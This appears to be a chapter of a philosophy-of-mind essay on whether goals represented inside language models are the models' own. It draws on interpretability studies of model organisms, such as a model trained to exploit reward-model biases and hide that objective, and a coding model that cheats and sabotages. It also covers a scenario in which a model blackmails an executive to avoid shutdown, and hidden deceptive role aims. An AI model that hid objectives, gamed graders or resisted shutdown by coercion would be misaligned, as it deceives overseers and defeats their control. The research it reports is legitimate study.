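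### Interrupting the line

A researcher could test directly whether the planned word is available outside the poem. She would give the model the line about the soldier, let it write "Prepared to face the", and check that the lens shows "fight". Then she would stop the model and ask it what the last word was going to be.

If the model answers "fight", it may only be inferring the word from the unfinished couplet, just as anyone at Mrs GP's table could see what her hand was reaching for. So the researcher runs the model again on the same text, but replaces its internal representation of "fight" with one of "light" at the tokens before the interruption, without intervening on the question or answer. If the model now answers "light", its answer depends on the planned word, because the visible text hasn't changed. If it still answers "fight", it is probably working out a likely ending from the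 text.

An earlier result makes it plausible that the answer would change. Researchers told a model that someone might have planted a thought in it, and injected the J-space vector for a word such as "lightning" into the prompt. In most trials the model named the injected word, and it didn't say the word before the point in its reply where it was supposed to name the thought. But naming an active word is different from reporting it as a plan. To separate the two, a researcher could leave "fight" in place, inject "piano" as well, and ask the model which word was going to end the line and whether it detected any other. A model that answered both questions with whichever word was stronger could report that a word was active, but not whether it planned to end the line with it.

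She could also ask the model whether the ending would suit a lullaby, or have it choose a picture to print beside the poem. If the planned word is widely available, swapping it should change both answers. Unrelated answers, such as which word ended the first line, should stay the same. If those change too, the swap may just be pushing the model toward "light" and bright things whatever the question.

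In the last step, the researcher gives the model a reason to change its plan. After "Prepared to face the", she tells it that the poem is for a nursery and mustn't mention violence, then lets it continue. Suppose it writes "morning light". If "fight" had faded from the lens before the model chose "morning", the instruction changed the plan. If "fight" stayed active until the final word, the instruction may only have kept the model from writing it. She could also tell the model, without ruling out violence, that the first line should have ended in "rain". If the model was aiming at a rhyme, it should then replace "fight" with a word like "pain".

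## Two trained-in objectives, one widespread and one confined to coding

A planned rhyme word steers a language model for one line, but training can give a model an aim that lasts from one conversation to the next. Researchers sometimes train a model to have a known flaw so that they can study the flaw, and they call such a model a model organism. Two model organisms from Anthropic differ in how widely their flaws show. One tries to please the systems that grade it, whatever the topic, while the other still misbehaves after safety training, but mainly when it writes code.

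### The grader-pleasing model

During training, another network, called a reward model, often scores a language model's answers. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues first taught a language model that reward models have certain biases. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) count 52 of these biases in *Diff Mining*, all of them false. For example, reward models supposedly prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even where it makes no sense, and answers that give the atomic number of any element they mention. Marks's team then trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and later to hide that it was doing so.

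The model also exploited biases that it had read about but never practiced exploiting. One bias that Marks's team held back for testing was that reward models give Spanish answers higher scores when they contain a color word. Holding a bias back works like Evans's test of teaching his two speakers a new name. Separate habits for each practiced bias would not lead the model to mention colors in Spanish, but a single goal of scoring well with reward models could, when combined with what the model had read about Spanish.

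A simpler explanation is that reading about color words in Spanish answers made the model more likely to write them. To rule this out, a researcher would need a model that had read the same documents but had never practiced exploiting any bias. If that model used color words just as often, the reading would be enough to explain them. It would also help to tell the grader-pleasing model about a new bias during a conversation and see whether its later answers changed.

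Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They conclude from their generalization tests that the rebuilt model has internalized its objective, and they report that attempts to expose the objective through conversation alone fail.

Four teams investigated the original model without knowing what Marks's team had trained it to do. Three found the objective, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal features. Kocher and colleagues point out that even tens of hours of work did not guarantee success.

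### The cheating model

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to cheat on a large share of them. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to, such as cooperating with malicious people and attempting sabotage.

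Safety training then made the model behave well in tests that resembled ordinary chats. But the model still misbehaved in agentic coding, where a model uses tools to work through a programming job in many steps.

### What the lens shows

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports results from applying the Jacobian lens to both models. Gurnee's team applied the lens to the grader-pleasing model as it began to answer three kinds of prompt. Some touched on a bias, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, some asked about the model itself, and some were meant to be neutral, such as "What is 17 times 23?"

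"Reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the top 25 words for all three kinds of question, most often when a bias was relevant. Neither appeared for any question in a comparison model without the objective. Gurnee's team suggest that the grader-pleasing model maintains a representation of its objective whatever the context.

The arithmetic question is less neutral than it looks, though. According to the biases that Kocher and colleagues quote, reward models rate answers to math questions more highly when they reassure the user that math can be difficult, and they favor numbers with a decimal place. So the question gave the model two chances to act on these biases. The 52 biases cover recipes, programming languages, chemistry, poetry and much else, so it is hard to find a question that avoids them all. "Tell me about yourself" may come closer, and "reward" and "bias" appeared there too.

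Gurnee's team also gave 40 ordinary coding prompts to the cheating model at three stages of its training: after the documents, after reinforcement learning and after safety training. The comparison model had received neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning. Half the prompts asked for a function for the user's own system, and the other half included a test the code had to pass. The team counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared among the top ten.

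In one example, the user asked for a function to validate credit card numbers. Gurnee's team made each model begin its answer with "I" and applied the lens to that token. The comparison model's top words included "code" and "request", while the cheating model's included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at all three stages.

The other coding prompts gave similar results. The comparison model showed almost no deception words, and the cheating model showed many. Reinforcement learning made them more common, and safety training made them less common without removing them. On prompts unrelated to coding, the lens showed no such signal at any stage.

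### Presence without proof of use

These readouts don't show that the words affect what either model does. Gurnee's team report no intervention on either model, such as removing the words to see whether its behavior changes.

The cheating model gives a specific reason for doubt, because deception words were already common after training on the documents, before reinforcement learning had rewarded it for cheating. It had learned a lot about cheating by then, which might be enough to explain the words.

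Training on a subject can leave traces of this kind. Kocher and colleagues mention that a model trained on documents about baking cakes may become more likely to say "cake" in unrelated contexts, which would be a poor reason to think it wants cake. They run a model on ordinary web text before and after extra training and look for words that the training made more likely. In the rebuilt grader-pleasing model, these words included "AI", "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (the programming language), and they matched at least a third of the 52 biases. "Reward" might appear on an arithmetic question for the same reason that "chocolate" did in web text, without being part of a goal.

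Even when a word is relevant to the current task, its strength in the lens is a poor guide to its effect on the model's answer. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) gave open models passages in different languages and asked questions, only some of which depended on knowing the language. A probe could recover the language either way, but the lens showed it more clearly when the question depended on it, so the lens readouts do reflect what the task requires. However, Mazaheri also compared three components of a model that changed the readout by nearly the same amount, and their effects on the model's answer differed by a factor of more than seven.

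*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) concludes that the lens is of limited use for monitoring when a harmless state and a harmful one involve the same concepts, since it lists words without their roles. For example, the lens would presumably also show "reward" and "bias" for a model that meant to warn people about biased reward models.

Gurnee's team find the lack of signal on non-coding prompts consistent with the cheating model having a flaw specific to coding. But it doesn't show that the flaw was always confined to coding, because the model was broadly misaligned before safety training, and the lens showed no deception words on non-coding prompts then either. These prompts may have given the model no occasion to misbehave, or it may be able to misbehave without such words in its J-space. Gurnee's team warn that a well-practiced behavior might bypass the J-space altogether.

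The researchers did run a causal test in another case, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was acting as an AI assistant that could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the representations that marked the scenario as artificial, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, so those representations had been helping to prevent blackmail.

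The same method could remove "reward" and "bias" from the grader-pleasing model before it wrote a recipe for banana bread. If the model no longer added chocolate, and also stopped including atomic numbers in its answers about chemistry, the two words would be part of what drives its behavior. If it still added chocolate, doing so might have become a habit, like lever-pressing in a heavily trained rat.

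A devaluation test would help separate these possibilities. The model could read a news story reporting that reward models now penalize chocolate, then answer a request for a banana bread recipe that doesn't mention the story. If it left out the chocolate but still gave atomic numbers, its goal would have combined with the news, as the briefly trained rat's knowledge of the pellets combined with its sickness. The story would have to contain no criticism of chocolate in banana bread, or the model could leave it out simply to improve the bread.

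### Withheld or unavailable?

Marks's team trained the grader-pleasing model to hide its objective, so a denial from it doesn't show that the objective is unavailable to its speech. A woman planning a surprise party for her husband may tell him that the cake in the car is for a colleague. She withholds her goal, but it is fully available to her speech and even determines which lie she tells. The man who avoids his brother without knowing it isn't withholding his aim, because it isn't available to his speech.

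A model trained not to mention its objective might use the objective to work out what to leave out of its answers, or it might lose whatever connection the objective had to its speech. In both cases it might tell a user that it only tries to be helpful.

One way to test whether a model is withholding its objective is to remove the reason for withholding it. The woman, for example, would tell her sister about the party. If the model states its objective when asked in a new language or an unfamiliar format, training probably taught it to withhold the objective in familiar settings. The answer must still come from the objective itself, because a model that has just put chocolate in a curry might infer its objective from the recipe.

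"Reward" and "bias" also appeared in the lens when Gurnee's team asked the model about itself. Two words it would need for a confession were therefore available for it to say, which is some evidence that it was withholding its objective. But that doesn't mean it could form the sentence "I try to please reward models".

Hidden objectives differ in how widespread they are. Anthropic's *AuditBench* contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior among them, and Anthropic trained all the models not to confess. Some of the behaviors appear in most conversations, and others only in specific contexts.

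### One domain or one process?

After safety training, the cheating model misbehaved mainly in agentic coding. This limits when it misbehaves, but more than one process could still use whatever goal it has. On a long programming job, a model has to plan its work, write and run code, read the results and report to the user. A goal of cheating could affect all of these.

People have goals like this too. A man may want to impress his father only when his father is in the room. At dinner he orders an expensive wine, exaggerates his salary and steers the conversation away from his divorce. If his father calls expensive wine vulgar, the man switches to beer. For the rest of the year the goal has no effect on him, but during dinner it is available to his reasoning and speech, and he adjusts how he pursues it according to what he hears.

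A woman's motor system sets a target for how wide to open her fingers whenever she picks something up. It does this in almost every part of her life, but she can't use the target in conversation or planning. A representation can therefore be active almost everywhere without being globally available. A goal limited to one domain can still be globally available while it is active.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that a model's misbehavior can be confined to narrow circumstances. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. Afterward, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, but none were when the user was bored on a road trip.

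In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of harmless chats and code with security flaws. They then asked it general questions, such as how to make money quickly or what it would wish for. When 20 percent of the training data was flawed code, fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers were misaligned. But when it had to format its answers as text inside Python code, the figure rose to 22.3 percent.

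The questions had nothing to do with programming, but something that looked like code was enough to bring out misbehavior well beyond writing flawed code. The same may be true of the cheating model, in which case "coding" only roughly describes where its flaw appears.

Safety training can also leave such a pattern behind. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o first on flawed code alone, then on 10,000 examples of harmless chat. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. With the Python format, it gave about ten times as many, but still only 0.41 percent.

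These experiments measure behavior, so they don't establish that a represented goal produced the answers. The model might have learned a nasty manner that it adopts around fish or code, without trying to bring about any outcome. To test for a goal, a researcher would have to give the model several ways to reach some outcome, block the one it preferred and see whether it found another.

### Fragmented minds

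Philosophers have long argued that people's beliefs guide them on some occasions and not on others. In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), David Lewis recalled that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. These three beliefs can't all be true. He held all three because his beliefs were divided into fragments that guided him in different situations. When he put the fragments together, he changed his mind about which way the street and the railroad ran.

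Andy Egan's "Seeing and Believing" (2008) describes people as having several compartmentalized systems of belief, each guiding different behavior in different contexts. Egan argues that this can be an advantage. If perception automatically produces beliefs, some of those beliefs will be false, and compartments keep a false belief from spreading to people's other beliefs.

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2022) develop a decision theory for fragmented minds. A standard theory represents a person's beliefs with one credence function, which assigns a degree of confidence to each possibility. Elga and Rayo use a family of credence functions, each tied to a condition under which the person makes choices. For example, a man may be unable to tell a visitor the code for his building over the phone but type it correctly whenever he stands at the keypad. One function represents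 his uncertainty about the code when he is on the phone, and another represents his beliefs when he is at the keypad.

While a fragment is active, it can guide reasoning, speech and action together, so it isn't a module like the one Fodor proposed for processing spoken sentences.

These theories are mostly about belief, but goals seem fragmented too. While doing her accounts on Sunday, a woman decides to spend less. She cancels a subscription, tells her sister about the plan and works out how much she will have saved by June. On Tuesday she sees a coat in a shop window and buys it without thinking of the plan.

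*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another account of people's limited access to information, which, as the title suggests, concerns how people process what they represent. On that account, the woman may have remembered her goal but not worked out that the coat would take her over her limit. If so, a friend could stop her by adding up what she had spent that month. If instead she couldn't access the goal in the shop, the friend would only need to ask, "Weren't you trying to save?"

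### Does fragmentation defeat the availability condition?

If a goal had to be available on every occasion to be the agent's own, fragmentation would disqualify all but very few human goals. The woman's goal of saving money would not be hers because it had no effect in the shop, and the man's goal of impressing his father would not be his because it has no effect at work.

But the condition concerns which processes can use a goal, and a goal can reach many processes without being accessible all the time. It makes more sense to ask which processes can use it while it is active. On Sunday, the woman's goal reaches her planning and speech and leads her to cancel a subscription.

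The condition still excludes some goals, even though any goal is active on some occasions. For example, the goal behind the movements of Mrs GP's left hand fails it. When the ice cream is in reach, she is awake, talking and thinking, so her reasoning and speech are working at the same time as the hand. But whichever occasion we choose, she can use the hand's goal in her reasoning and speech only by observing what the hand does.

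The case of the sleepwalker Kenneth Parks is less clear. If a represented goal guided him, it could have been available to most of his other working capacities, because few were working at the time. Availability should then carry little weight, as with systems that have only one task, and Levy's point that Parks couldn't compare what he was doing with anything he cared about counts for more.

Availability therefore varies both in how many processes can use a goal while it is active and in how often it is active. A goal that few processes can ever use is unlikely to be the agent's own, even if it is often active. When many processes can use a goal but only on some occasions, it is usually more accurate to attribute it to the agent with a qualification. Knowing that the man wants to impress his father when they are together is enough to predict the wine, the salary and the silence about the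 divorce, whereas a colleague who thinks he always wants to impress people will be wrong about him at work.

How much the qualification matters depends on integration. Elga and Rayo hold that rationality often requires people to think in ways that make their minds more unified. When a friend reminds the woman in the shop that she is trying to save, she puts the coat back, or decides that she needs it and will save more next month. Either way, she has weighed the goal she formed on Sunday against her wish for the coat. If no reminder could ever get her to weigh the two against each other, it would be harder to say that one person had both goals.

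A researcher could run a similar test on the cheating model. She would start with an ordinary conversation in which the model explains why programmers shouldn't deceive the people who rely on their code. Then, in the same conversation, she would give it an agentic coding task of the kind on which it usually cheats. If it cheated less than it did after a conversation of the same length about gardening, what it said in the chat would have affected how it coded. She would also have to check that the talk of honesty hadn't just made the task look less like the ones in its training.

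If it cheated just as often, she could interrupt it halfway through and ask whether the work met the standard it had described earlier. It might admit that the work fell short, correct it and stop cheating for the rest of the job. Or it might explain fluently why the work was dishonest, then cheat again in the next file.

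## Goals of users and role-played characters

The goal behind the movements of Mrs GP's anarchic hand was available to too little of her to be her own, but a goal can be available to a whole system and still seem to be someone else's. Suppose a user asks a language model for a play about a man who poisons his uncle for an inheritance. The model has to work out which poison the nephew could get, write his speeches about the money and have him lie to the inspector. If the user adds that the uncle has changed his will, the model has to give the nephew a new plan. The nephew's goal is available for the model's reasoning, speech and other behavior, and new information affects it, but few people would say that the model wants the inheritance.

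### A goal in a text file

Language agents make goals available in an unusually simple way. A language agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop and stores the agent's goals, plans and memories as sentences. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) takes as its main example the agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues created for a simulated town called Smallville.

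Each of these agents has a text file called the memory stream. It includes a backstory with the agent's long-term goals, and the program adds what the agent observes, concludes and plans. At the end of each day, the language model GPT-3.5 uses the file to write a plan for the next day. The file gets too long to use in full, so the program selects entries by how recent, important and relevant they are.

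Suppose an agent's backstory includes the sentence "I want to open a bakery". The agent can plan around this goal, tell its neighbors about it, look for a shop to rent, and change its plans if the rent goes up. The goal itself may be harder to change. The agent also draws general conclusions from its experiences, and one might be that it hates getting up early. But the program could select the bakery sentence again the following week unless something deleted it.

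Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't think that the Smallville agents have a global workspace, because everything an agent processes enters its memory stream without competing for entry. They propose a design that keeps the same language model but has separate modules for perceptions, for beliefs, and for desires and plans, working in parallel. At regular intervals, the program would pick perhaps 50 items that could enter a central workspace. Ten would be the most salient perceptions, and the rest would be the beliefs, desires and plans that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency. The workspace would use these items to make coherent plans and choose actions, then send the results back to the modules.

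Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design has everything global workspace theory requires, and they use thought experiments to reject stricter requirements. For example, some theorists think a workspace must have limited capacity. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would not stop being conscious. They conclude that if the theory is correct, an agent with this design would have experiences. They regard it as uncontroversial that the agent would at least be access-conscious, which is the claim that matters for availability.

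But the workspace would make any goal in the file available, whoever put it there. If a stranger replaced "open a bakery" with "become mayor", the agent would plan a campaign and ask its neighbors for votes. Becoming mayor would then be as available to it as opening a bakery was before.

The preprint *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (2026) raises a related worry about relevance. If a user chooses which documents a system can search and defines what counts as relevant, there is "a homunculus in the loop", and the system's apparent sense of what matters may be the user's. One of the preprint's tests for a workspace is to change a system's goal, keep its inputs the same and check whether it selects different information and acts differently in a coherent way. The agent with the edited file could easily pass this test, because the test shows that a goal controls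 the system but not that the goal is the system's own.

A goal can be someone's own even if another person gave it to her. A woman may want to win a chess tournament only because her father sent her to lessons when she was six, but she still wants to win it. Whether she endorses the goal once she thinks about its history is a separate question.

The overnight edit is troubling mainly because it can replace the goal while leaving the agent's memories unchanged, so the file still contains a year of notes about ovens and rents. If the agent noticed that its new goal didn't fit these notes, or kept looking for a shop, its goals would be integrated with its memories. If it dropped the bakery without any sign of conflict, its goal would depend on one line of text and almost nothing else it represented. Integration thus helps answer the objection about who wrote the file.

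### Pursuing someone else's goal

Integration is less useful for telling whether a goal is the model's own when the model works for a user. Suppose a user asks it to get him to Lisbon by Friday. The model compares flights, books one, and finds a train when the airline cancels. The goal shapes everything the model does in the conversation, including its response to the cancellation, but the user is the one who wants to be in Lisbon.

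A lawyer and her client both want him to stay out of prison, but their goals are separate, and hers would end if he fired her. The model may likewise have its own goal that the user reach Lisbon, which it pursues as a means of helping him. If he changes his mind, it should cancel the ticket. In that case, the availability condition correctly classifies the goal as the model's own, as long as an observer describes the goal correctly.

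The poisoner in the play is harder to explain this way. A novelist who writes such a character reasons from his goal and speaks in his voice, but she doesn't want him to get the money, and she'll have him arrested if that makes a better book. She has a belief about his goal, just as Mrs GP had a belief about what her hand was reaching for.

If the model works like the novelist, the nephew's goal isn't even a represented goal of the model, because it doesn't steer the model toward the inheritance. But the model might choose each of the nephew's lines by working out what would get him the money, and then his goal would steer the model for as long as it wrote his part. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers need to know how models represent the characters they write.

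### Whose perspective does the model represent?

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Users talk to a persona called the Assistant, and the researchers compare the model to an author writing about the Assistant as a character in a novel. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and used its activations on these stories to find a representation of each emotion. They then used a similar method on dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, varying the two speakers' emotions independently.

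The model represented the current speaker's fear, for example, in much the same way whether the speaker was the human or the assistant. It had a second, almost unrelated representation for the other participant's fear. The pattern was the same when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2".

These representations mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text. One probe for a character's lasting emotional state seemed promising, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. The model might still infer a character's mood from earlier text when needed.

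Sofroniew and colleagues did not run the same test on goals. If goals work like emotions, a researcher who found an active representation of revenge could infer that revenge mattered to the current speaker, but she would still have to find out whether that speaker was the Assistant or a character it was playing.

Even so, representations that the model uses for any speaker can affect what it chooses as the Assistant. The researchers asked the model to choose between two activities at a time and scored each activity based on those choices. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, while formatting data into tables scored 1374. Boosting the representation of "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and boosting "hostile" lowered it by 303.

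J-space seems to favor the Assistant's perspective only after post-training, which teaches a base model trained to predict text to answer as the Assistant. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the two stages on a message from a user who has taken 8000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and reports that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", before the message was over, the lens showed "pain" and "feels" in the base model but "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the post-trained model, which match the Assistant's assessment of the dose.

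Gurnee's team also had the post-trained model play 40 characters, including a demon, a parent and a poet. At the token marking the start of the Assistant's turn, the lens often showed "fictional" and "disclaimer". Neither ranked highly there when the model answered as Claude, and neither ever ranked highly when the base model read the same transcripts. The words also appeared in 12 longer conversations in which the Assistant gradually stopped behaving like Claude.

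So the base model seems to treat the demon and the Assistant alike, while the post-trained model marks the demon's lines as a departure from how it would normally answer. This is some evidence that the post-trained model works like the novelist. But post-training may just have taught it to attach disclaimers to role-play, and Gurnee's team don't report testing what the two words do.

A researcher could test this by removing these words from J-space while the model plays a thief. If the words help keep the thief's goals inside the story, removing them should make the model more likely to carry those goals into the user's next request. This is plausible because removing such words changed the model's behavior in the blackmail test.

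### Arguing for the option it didn't choose

In another experiment, Gurnee's team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes on which people reasonably disagree, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. When the model had a clear preference, they asked again but wrote the beginning of its answer themselves, so that it appeared to have chosen the other option.

Right after these words, "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens. It was much weaker in the base model, and also in the post-trained model when the researchers made it begin with the option it preferred. They also made the post-trained model begin with a false statement, such as the wrong capital of a country, or with an obviously wrong choice for someone else, such as higher food prices for a cost-of-living campaigner. In these cases, other signs of conflict appeared in the lens, such as "false" and "despite", but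 "BUT" was much weaker.

Instead, the model argued for the option it had originally rejected in 88 percent of cases. In 11 percent it stopped, and in the one remaining case it took the choice back but said that it had no preferences. After an inserted false statement or a wrong choice for someone else, it almost always corrected itself or stopped, arguing for the mistake only 3 percent of the time. The model can therefore retract words that researchers have put into its answer, but it almost never did so when the words contradicted its own stated preference.

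If the model first preferred animal welfare and then argued for cheap food, the preference for cheap food has the better claim to be its own, judged by availability while it is arguing. The model gives reasons for cheap food and defends it in words. For the earlier preference, the lens shows only "BUT", a general sign of conflict that contains nothing about animals, and nobody has shown that it affects the answer.

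The model might be like a debater who is assigned a side she disagrees with, argues well for cheap food, and then votes for the animal welfare bill. Or it might be like the participants in a "choice blindness" experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005). They chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the experimenters secretly handed them the photograph of the other one. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had chosen it. Unlike the debater, they had no reason to think the choice they were defending wasn't their own.

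A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by letting the model finish its argument for cheap food, then asking it to plan a month of menus for a cafeteria. If it picked eggs from better-kept hens and saved money elsewhere, its earlier preference would still be guiding its choices. If it picked the cheapest eggs, its argument might have changed its preference, at least for that conversation. The researcher would also need to run the same task without the argument to see what the model normally chooses.

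The earlier preference is more plausibly the model's own, because the model expressed it without anyone writing the answer for it. But this evidence is limited until someone shows that the preference affects more than the model's answers to questions of this kind.

### Three possible additions to availability

Someone who thinks availability is not enough could also require the goal to prevail when it conflicts with others. Gurnee's team report a relevant test with Claude Haiku 4.5. In 100 scenarios, instructions gave the model a professional role with a hidden deceptive aim, and then a user asked an innocent question. One role was a medical consultant meant to push traditional remedies over evidence-based medicine. An answer scored 1 if it promoted the hidden aim and 0 if the model refused and told the user about the aim.

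The model averaged 0.38. The researchers then trained it to give thoughtful answers when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. After this training, it averaged 0.05 in the same scenarios, with no interruptions. Removing the representations of 63 words connected with ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.23. These representations were therefore part of the reason the model usually acted honestly instead of pursuing the aim that came with its role.

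Honesty prevailed over pushing remedies, but this does not show that honesty had become the model's own goal or that pushing remedies had not. An agent often acts against one of its own goals, as the woman who wanted to save money did when she bought a coat. A goal can also prevail without being the agent's own, as in the preference experiment, where the model usually argued for the option that the researchers had chosen for it.

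Another possible requirement is that the goal persist across tasks and roles. The nephew's goal should disappear when the play is finished, whereas the aim of helping the user should carry over to the next request. But people have many brief goals of their own. The driver's goal of getting home lasts only until she gets there, and a wish for a glass of water may last a minute.

A goal that persists isn't necessarily the agent's own either. An undercover police officer may spend three years helping smugglers move their goods, planning routes, boasting about deliveries and keeping up the act even with his landlord. His apparent goal of getting rich from smuggling outlasts many of his real ones, but it belongs to the man he is pretending to be. It would disappear when his colleagues arrested the gang, so an observer needs to see what he does when he no longer has to pretend.

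A third proposal is that the system must attribute the goal to itself, as in "I want to help" rather than "the nephew wants the money". But when the model speaks as the nephew, it writes "I want the money", and the word "I" doesn't show whether the speaker is the nephew or the Assistant. Training can also change what a model says about its goals without changing the goals, as it may have done with the grader-pleasing model. And a person can have an aim that he would sincerely deny, like the man who avoids his brother.

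For language models, persistence through a change of role is the most useful of these conditions, because a researcher can end the play and see which goals remain. Conflict is also useful if she varies the stakes. If the user mentions halfway through the play that his own uncle is coming to dinner and asks whether the poison would really work, a model that was only writing a character should stop helping the nephew. Self-attribution is weaker evidence, since a model can learn to claim or deny almost anything about itself.

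### The model or the character?

Whether a goal persists also depends on what we attribute it to. In Smallville, every resident runs on GPT-3.5. If one resident wants to become mayor and another wants to stop her, GPT-3.5 helps plan both campaigns. It would be odd to say that GPT-3.5 wants her both to win and to lose, because it never weighs one goal against the other.

Each resident's goal interacts with the other entries in that resident's file, and it could survive if the programmers replaced GPT-3.5 with another model. A resident, made up of a file, a program and whatever model the program uses, is therefore a better candidate for having the goal than the model alone. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini similarly hold that a stored sentence counts as an agent's desire because of the role the program gives it.

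Ordinary chatbots also raise the question of what a goal belongs to, since one set of weights may serve thousands of conversations at once. In a 2025 paper on what people talk to when they talk to language models, David Chalmers favors something like the thread of a conversation and rejects both the weights and any particular machine. Different machines may continue the same thread from one turn to the next. On this view, a goal of booking a flight to Lisbon belongs to the thread in which the user asked for it, where it can interact with what the user says about their budget.

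Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people should understand chatbots as playing characters, including the helpful assistant. The Assistant can still book a real seat on a plane, whereas the nephew never receives any money, so their goals differ even if both seem fictional. Anyone predicting which flight the Assistant will book has to take its goal into account, whether or not it is a character.

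Gurnee's team found that the base model already has something like a global workspace, although no character's point of view seems to have a special place in it. They compare this to reports of people who lose their sense of self under psychedelic drugs but remain conscious. A base model writing the nephew's part could make his goal widely available without another character, such as the Assistant, playing him as a role.

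In the post-trained model, the boundary between the Assistant and a role can also be unclear. Suppose a user asks the Assistant to play the nephew and gives it an email account that he says is part of the game. Speaking as the nephew, the model writes to the uncle's lawyer to ask about the will. The lawyer replies, and the model realizes that he is real. If it then apologizes to him, its goal was to play the part. If it instead asks how soon the money could be paid, the nephew's goal is also guiding what the model does outside the game.
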